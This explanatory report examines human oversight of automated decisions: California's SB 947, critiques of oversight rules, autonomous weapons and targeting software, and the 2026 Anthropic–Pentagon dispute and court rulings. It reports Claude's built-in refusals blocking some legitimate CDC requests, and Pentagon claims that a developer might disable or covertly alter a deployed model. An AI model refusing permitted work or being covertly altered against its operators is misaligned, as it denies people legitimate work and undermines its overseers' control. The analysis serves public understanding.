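Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded too few parcels. Her manager checks the scanner's records, finds the same low number and confirms the decision. He has followed the procedure without learning that the scanner was broken for two weeks. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a June version of the bill would have required the reviewer to investigate independently. That requirement might have led the manager to speak to the packer.

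Employers may also dispute that they relied "primarily" on the system. The law does not define the word, as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes. A manager could say that he relied on his own opinion of the packer, even if he formed that opinion by reading her score. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. In a case about these duties, once someone shows that a system was part of the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

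The packer must also receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must include a human contact, who need not be the person who did the checking. The packer can also ask for a description of her own data. An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 per violation, and courts can also award punitive damages.

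The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). As a result, SB 947 gives workers in California a right to a human decision when software recommends firing them, but not when it rejects their job applications.

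### The criticism of oversight rules

All these rules assume that a person will improve the decision, or at least protect those it affects. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and the rest require human input to be meaningful.

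Green first argues from experiments that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. Requiring "meaningful" input does not solve the problem if nobody knows how to produce it. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

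He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency facing objections to a biased or unreliable system can answer that a trained official has the final say. The public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected, and when the system makes a mistake, the agency can blame the official, as the benefits office could blame its caseworker.

Experiments give reasonable support to the argument about what people can do, although results vary by task and people tend to do better with an AI system than without one. Green's survey is weaker evidence that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems, because it examined what policies require and cannot show what agencies would have bought without them. Robodebt went ahead after the government had removed most of the human checks, so officials do not always need a human reviewer to make a bad system acceptable.

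*Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, extends the criticism to companies and commentators. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" confuses receiving information with having control. Someone kept in the loop about a project expects to receive updates, not to run it. A supplier can truthfully use the phrase when a caseworker sees every recommendation, while a buyer takes it to mean that the caseworker controls the outcome.

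They also point out that the law itself can give companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. An EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, did this by leaving out systems in which a human played a role. They see a similar problem in the GDPR, which grants extra rights only when a decision is solely automated. They slightly overstate this when they suggest that decisions with human involvement have no GDPR protection. People can ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them however it makes its decisions, and *OQ v Land Hessen* extended the extra rights to some scores that a lender then acts on.

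Wilson and colleagues propose that anyone who encounters the phrase ask whether the human helps to train the system or to make decisions, how she affects the decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. The benefits office could answer the last question with results from planting errors and rechecking files. Without such results, the public has no good reason to treat the caseworker as a safeguard.

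### Proving oversight before relying on it

Agencies now tend to adopt an algorithm and add a person to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require an agency to first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the system without approval.

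The benefits office might get this evidence from a trial on old files, which would stop no payments. Caseworkers would judge some files alone and others with the software's recommendations, while the software would judge all of them by itself. Independent staff would establish the right answers. If caseworkers caught 20% of the software's errors when given three minutes per file and 80% when given twenty, the office could not promise effective oversight while allowing only three minutes.

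The same trial results could count as a success or a failure, depending on how the public weighs a wrongful stop against a missed fraud. Someone has to choose those weights before anyone can judge the results, which is a good reason for Green's public stage.

His proposal has drawbacks too. Caseworkers may be more careful during a trial than in their ordinary work, so the office would need to repeat the test later and after each software update. Small councils may be unable to afford this. Delay also harms people if the existing staff make more mistakes than the system would, as Flint's residents found when the city returned to a less accurate way of choosing which pipes to dig up. The people approving a system may also lack information they need. Australia's Cabinet approved the proposal that became Robodebt after officials had left out the legal warning.

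These are reasons to require more proof for systems that could do more harm, just as Canada requires more human involvement for them. A system that sorts letters could start after a short test, while one that can cut off people's income should have to pass a full trial.

### The right to challenge a decision

Defenders of rules requiring human decisions can accept much of Green's argument. Even if a reviewer catches few errors, people can still enforce a legal duty to involve one. OQ could use Article 22 to dispute SCHUFA's refusal to explain her score. Cigna's patients could proceed with part of their case because their plans promised that a medical director would decide. Neither case required proof that a human would have decided better.

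The reply is strongest when people use their right to appeal. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (West Hawaii Today, 2025) reports that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, cited Kaiser Family Foundation figures that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Some patients who did not appeal had no case, but others probably did not know that they could, or were too ill to try. An insurer could lose every appeal and still save money on the denied claims that nobody disputes.

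A right protects people better when enforcing it does not depend entirely on the person harmed by the decision. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, a regulator can look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. Rules that make organisations keep evidence also help, since a claimant cannot see how long a caseworker spent on his file. These measures are compatible with requiring proof before use. Even if a trial shows that caseworkers catch 80% of errors, the people affected by the other 20% will still need a way to reopen their cases.

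The effect of SB 947 depends heavily on who can enforce it. Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages under the law. They left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A packer whose employer dismisses her in August 2027 should receive a notice that a person confirmed the system's output. If she doubts it, she can complain to the commissioner, but the employer will have to prove that the check took place only if the commissioner or a prosecutor pursues her case.

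## Human judgment over the use of force

A packer who wrongly loses her job can complain to a commissioner, but a complaint cannot help a civilian killed in a mistaken airstrike, so in war it matters even more who judges an attack before it happens. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The main legal limits come from international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These rules apply to every weapon, but they do not expressly require a person to approve each strike.

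### From intelligence to strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the result of an attack. In this invented example, an army wants to destroy rocket launchers that its enemy has mounted on lorries and hidden in a valley.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Commanders decide what their forces may attack | How much risk to civilians is acceptable |
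| Finding | Drone footage and intercepted calls point to a lorry | Whether the information is reliable |
| Identifying | An analyst or a program concludes that the lorry carries rockets | Whether there is an innocent explanation |
| Approving | A commander authorises an attack | Whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive |
| Launching | A crew sends the weapon | Whether anything has changed since the approval |
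| Selecting and striking | The weapon reaches the valley and hits a vehicle | Whether this is the right vehicle, and whether to call off the attack |
| Assessing | Analysts study what the weapon hit | Whether the attack was a mistake, and what to change |

With a remotely piloted drone, a person can make all these judgments. AI can also help find and identify the lorry while people do the rest. An autonomous weapon differs at the selecting stage because, once someone activates it, it can choose a target and attack without further human intervention. The crew might give it a description of a launcher, and its software would select the lorry.

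The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of these weapons do not use AI.

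The same weapon can leave more or less of the decision to attack to a person, depending on the army's instructions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to make the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. An army could change the operator's role on the same drone by rewriting its procedures.

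### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

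A commander could therefore exercise judgment by deciding to send a weapon into the valley for half an hour, even if nobody sees the lorry before the weapon hits it. Much of the directive is meant to make that earlier judgment reliable.

- **Testing.** The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it.
- **Limits.** The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.
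- **Controls.** Trained operators must be able to tell what the system is doing, which actions are theirs, and how to switch its functions on and off.
- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. Three must approve it again before troops receive it.

A weapon may need both approvals again if the armed forces substantially change its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings. But the officials review a type of weapon and its intended use, so they cannot know who will be present each time it is used.

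Semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by intercepting incoming attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects rather than people. A warship may have to stop 30 missiles in a minute, leaving an operator two seconds to approve each interception. She can realistically decide when to switch the system on and off, but not which missiles it should intercept.

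The directive excludes cyber operations and systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably would not cover a program that only recommends names for a target list, even if officers approved almost every name.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to review and update the directive within 90 days. A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

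Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and warned that weaker testing could lead to the deaths of US troops and civilians. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks caused by software recommending the wrong target.

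The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text was publicly known by late November, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has weakened the testing rules, clarified them or missed its deadline. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the rules are unchanged, because the Pentagon had already revised another important document that year without telling the public.

That document was its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, which it revised in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future, which predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

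A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This account and the chapter's can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the assurance of human involvement covers only "critical" decisions, and an army could keep it more easily by treating fewer decisions as critical.

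Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it. The command will supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, which makes the missing text more important. The meaning of "fully autonomous" had also mattered in February, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over how the military could use the company's model.

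### The Senate's version

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but would need Congress to change a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

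The draft bill is more specific than the directive about what this means. It would require the systems to let people supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something failed. The systems would also have to give their controllers adequate information and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would write the existing review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

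These rules would keep a human on the loop but would not require anyone to approve each strike. The committee largely supported lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its demand for records is still an improvement, because if a weapon hit the wrong lorry, investigators could find out whether the software had misread the image or the commander had described the target badly.

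Testing would depend partly on a Pentagon office whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A requirement for realistic tests will achieve little if the office cannot afford to run them.

The committee finished its draft on 10 June, and it was still a committee draft when the Arms Control Association reported on it that summer. Committee approval does not make a rule binding, because both chambers of Congress must still pass the same text before the president can sign it. The chambers often drop or rewrite a committee's provisions.

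### Lavender

The best-known dispute over human approval of targets concerns software that identifies targets, not a weapon. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to the report, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war, and the army let officers rely on the list even though it had checked a sample and found about 10% of the results wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the review reportedly served mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

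If those figures are right, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people on the list might not have been militants. The check could not have found most of the likely mistakes, because many of the people mistaken for militants would also have been men. The investigation describes the system confusing militants with their relatives, police officers, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

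The figures come from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They had served in the war and their accounts supported one another, so their evidence deserves some weight. But nobody has published the computer logs that could confirm the 20 seconds or the error rate, and practice may have varied between units. The 37,000 figure counts people the system marked, whether or not the army attacked them.

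The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. According to Outlook India's (2026) summary, the army says that its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, and that human analysts then identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike. This account contradicts the claim that software produced the target list, but not the claim about time, because an authorised officer can approve a target in 20 seconds.

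Even on the critics' account, the army kept humans in the loop, because someone approved each name and people carried out the bombing. A rule against autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the failure they describe. If their account is accurate, that failure was similar to Cigna's batch denials, but with people's lives at stake.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukraine's state news agency initially reported two deaths and nine injuries. A New York Times investigation, which Outlook India summarises, found that people directed the drone towards the station and AI then selected the exact target, probably propane tanks.

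The investigation relied on wreckage as well as witnesses. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators identified a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise objects by sight. This is good evidence that the drone could choose a target, but weaker evidence that it did so that day, because an operator could still have been watching or steering at the end. The Ukrainian officials involved are also fighting Russia, which has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

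If the account is right, people sent an armed drone to a petrol station, and software chose only what to hit there. Civilians would have been in danger whichever part of the station the drone hit, so having a person make the final choice might not have saved anyone. The case therefore supports looking closely at the limits people set before launch, since a badly chosen area can make an attack unlawful before the weapon selects a target.

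### The case for setting limits beforehand

Supporters of autonomous weapons, and some who only want to regulate them, argue that commanders can control a weapon by setting limits before launch on what it may attack, where and for how long.

Suppose that two civilian lorries normally drive through the valley each hour, and that the weapon mistakes 1 in 100 of them for a rocket launcher. If it patrols for ten hours, it will encounter 20 civilian lorries, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.2. If the commander limits the patrol to half an hour, it will encounter one, and the expected number falls by 95%, to 0.01, with no improvement to the software.

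Commanders already accept responsibility for weapons they cannot control all the way to impact. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and it may hit someone who entered the area after the crew fired. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. On this view, a commander must above all know enough about the weapon and the area to predict the effects. A commander who understood the weapon, set its limits and accepted that others could blame her would meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

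Supporters also argue that requiring approval in the last few seconds is often unrealistic. An enemy can jam the radio link, and an operator who must give permission would then lose the weapon or the target. Even with a good link, she may see only a blurred image for a few seconds and be under severe stress, like the crew of the USS Vincennes when they shot down an airliner.

An international group of government experts has adopted part of this approach. In a report agreed in September 2026, the group asked states to place appropriate limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. People must also be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase.

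The argument is strongest when the nature of the target does not change and civilians are unlikely to be near it. A missile flying towards a warship, for example, remains a threat however often someone checks it. Neither condition holds reliably in the valley, where a lorry that carried rockets in the morning may carry families in the afternoon.

### The case for judgment at the moment of force

Opponents reply that planners cannot foresee everything that will matter when a weapon strikes. Suppose villagers flee fighting, and 60 civilian lorries drive through the valley during the half-hour patrol. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.6, even though the weapon stays within all its limits. If the villagers have loaded the lorries with water pipes that look like rocket tubes, the weapon may mistake far more than 1 in 100 of them for targets. Someone watching live video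 might notice children sitting on the pipes.

Just Security describes a similar problem, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval lets the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it, and whether the commander is responsible if they hit something else.

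The directive offers some protection by requiring a weapon to stop or request instructions when it cannot stay within its limits. However, software can apply this rule only to changes it can detect. It can easily detect that the weapon has reached the edge of the valley, but it may not recognise that a column of lorries is an evacuation or that a soldier is trying to surrender.

Opponents also argue that a person's approval can become meaningless when it is rushed. If an officer has 20 seconds for each name, the army has kept the approval step but removed the investigation that made it valuable. Supporters of advance limits can use the same evidence to argue that last-minute approval is overrated. But an army could respond to the problem either by dropping the approval step or by giving officers more time, and the evidence on Lavender does not show which is better.

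Whether people can take more time over a decision depends on why it is fast. A ship's crew has to respond before an incoming missile hits, and waiting could kill them. An army does not usually have to decide within 20 seconds whether to attack a suspected militant asleep at home. It sets that pace through the number of targets it wants to attack and the number of analysts it assigns, much as the benefits office chooses to give each file three minutes.

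Jamming does not always rule out human approval. When small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, Ukrainian operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could continue if they then lost the signal. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar arrangement for new interceptor drones, in which an operator picks the incoming drone and gives the order, and the interceptor completes the interception. An army can therefore ask for approval shortly before the link becomes unreliable, even if it cannot keep control to the last second. Both examples come from one side in a war, and neither shows how well the operators judged.

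In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or radars. This would rule out attacks on houses and ordinary lorries, which become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. That use can end before the weapon arrives. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough.

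It is sensible to restrict autonomous weapons that target objects and ban those that target people. Limits on where and when a weapon operates can do most of an operator's job, perhaps better, when the target is a radar on an empty hillside, but not when it is a person, whose status can change by dropping a rifle. Under a ban, an army might lose more of its own soldiers if it had to keep operators near the front. A ban also would not guarantee good judgment when humans decide whom to attack, since a remote operator may have no more time to look than the officers who reportedly checked Lavender's names.

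### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. States add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as mines or blinding lasers. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

Most governments appeared to want binding rules. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. But the states meeting in Geneva decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal that most countries support.

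The fullest account of the result is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. It compares the main proposals with what the states adopted.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
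| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair of the relevant committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted on 20 November | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The experts will write an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president says the states agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the rules should bind the states that joined it.

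The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. The argument about revision is fair, given how quickly the weapons are changing, but the same flexibility makes it easy for a government to drop its commitments when a war makes them inconvenient.

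The seven countries that wanted a protocol by 2027 said states should negotiate their remaining disagreements rather than repeat the same discussion. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) says campaigners blamed major military powers, including the United States and Russia, for resisting stronger language. China's position was less clear. It had abstained in October, but its defence ministry said in March that military AI must remain under human control, and it has supported negotiations under the convention.

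The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC, however, said states had missed an opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The decision goes further than the experts' previous mandate, which was only to agree on elements that an instrument might contain. Those elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, limits on targets, time and area, measures against automation bias, and a statement that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general principles and failed to agree on specific bans. A November 2024 draft would have banned using these weapons without "context-appropriate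 human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That wording would still have left each army to decide what its context required.

A binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers has 111 of the convention's 128 members, and states agreed on it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons in war. Autonomous weapons, however, are already spreading, and the countries that build many of them are among those resisting a treaty. A protocol without those countries could still influence what their allies buy and what the public will tolerate, but it would not stop them from using the weapons. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology. But if every such country is included, each of them can block the text in 2028.

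### Why nuclear weapons are different

Governments have found it much easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use these weapons. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, not treaties. The Senate committee's draft would turn part of the US promise into law by banning AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

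A government gives up less by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons than by making a similar promise about drones. It may never have to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, whereas an army may choose thousands of targets in a month. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, which is very little time to decide on a nuclear response but more than a ship's crew has against a short-range missile. The possible harm is also so great that few people would accept a mistaken launch in return for a faster average response.

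Human judgment can draw on knowledge that a warning system lacks. In 1983, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, a consideration nobody had built into the system. The satellites had detected reflected sunlight, which the system misidentified as missile launches. Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, but if he had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors might have had only minutes to respond.

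Keeping a person in the final decision does not guarantee that the next officer will have the information or the confidence to do the same. The three Western powers' pledge at least covers the actions that inform a decision. The Senate committee's ban is narrower and omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. Under the committee's text, a president would still have to order the launch, but could be choosing from targets that software had selected.

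## Who sets the limits: developers, customers, courts or legislatures

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company may have firm views about what its product should never do. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed over such limits with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The dispute reached two US courts, which ruled in opposite directions.

### How each party can limit a use

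Suppose the developer of the benefits software wants a caseworker to look at the file before anyone loses their income. The developer, the benefits office, a court or a legislature could each try to ensure that this happens.

| Who sets the limit | Means | What it could look like at the benefits office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usage policy | The office agrees not to stop payments without a caseworker's approval | The developer cannot see what the office does |
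| Developer | Built-in refusal | The software will not stop a payment until a caseworker approves | It also delays stops that are plainly right, such as when a claimant has died |
| Developer | Restricted access | Only offices that have tested their reviewers can buy the stop function | Other offices buy from a competitor |
| Customer | Contract terms | The office insists on being free to make any lawful use of the software | The developer refuses to sell |
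| Customer | Choice of supplier | The office buys software without the restriction | No other product is good enough |
| Court | Ruling | A judge decides whether the office broke the law | Nobody sues, or the harm comes first |
| Legislature | Statute | Parliament bans automatic stops, whichever software an office uses | The law comes late or is too vague |

A developer can forbid the same use through a usage policy or a built-in refusal. The customer agrees to follow the policy, and if it breaks that agreement, the developer can end the contract or sue, provided it finds out. A built-in refusal works without the developer having to discover the misuse, but only for uses that the software can recognise.

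*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, adds safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and has customers agree to a usage policy.

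Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. They score each request for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting Claude choose and attack human targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the two exclusions.

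Built-in limits can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon did not object to the two exclusions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

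That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

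Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to treat Claude as essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without the exclusions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat the same company as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

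Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

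In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for a role in approving operations, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close".

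Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), because the Pentagon had used two laws. It won a temporary order in San Francisco on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supplies while the United States was at war with Iran.

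### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's order covered all AI contracts, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. According to a leaked memo described in the San Francisco court's order, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly included in the deal was "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just made a deal with the customer Anthropic was losing, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works.

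A technical safeguard and a contractual exclusion protect against different things. A filter that checks each request can stop an officer who ignores the contract, but it may miss surveillance split into thousands of ordinary-looking searches. A contractual exclusion covers those searches, but the developer may never learn about them. For real protection, a developer would need both, as well as some way to inspect how the customer used the system.

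Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court records collected in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another, so the dispute did not simply divide the military from the technology industry.

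### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through equipment the Pentagon bought. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

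The Pentagon had also retreated from its main factual claim. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it.

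She also found serious faults in the procedure. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he had only asserted that none were available. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included the hostile announcements by Trump and Hegseth, the lack of any recorded security concern before the dispute became public, and Michael's friendly email. The government was also discussing using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work, which would be strange if it feared sabotage.

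Anthropic did not win every claim. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken only provisional steps or none. She also did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, writing that it was free to choose its own AI supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. This case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

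Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read alongside "sabotage" and "malicious", and that the Pentagon therefore had to show a bad motive. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed, holding that training Claude not to perform certain tasks manipulated the product and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive.

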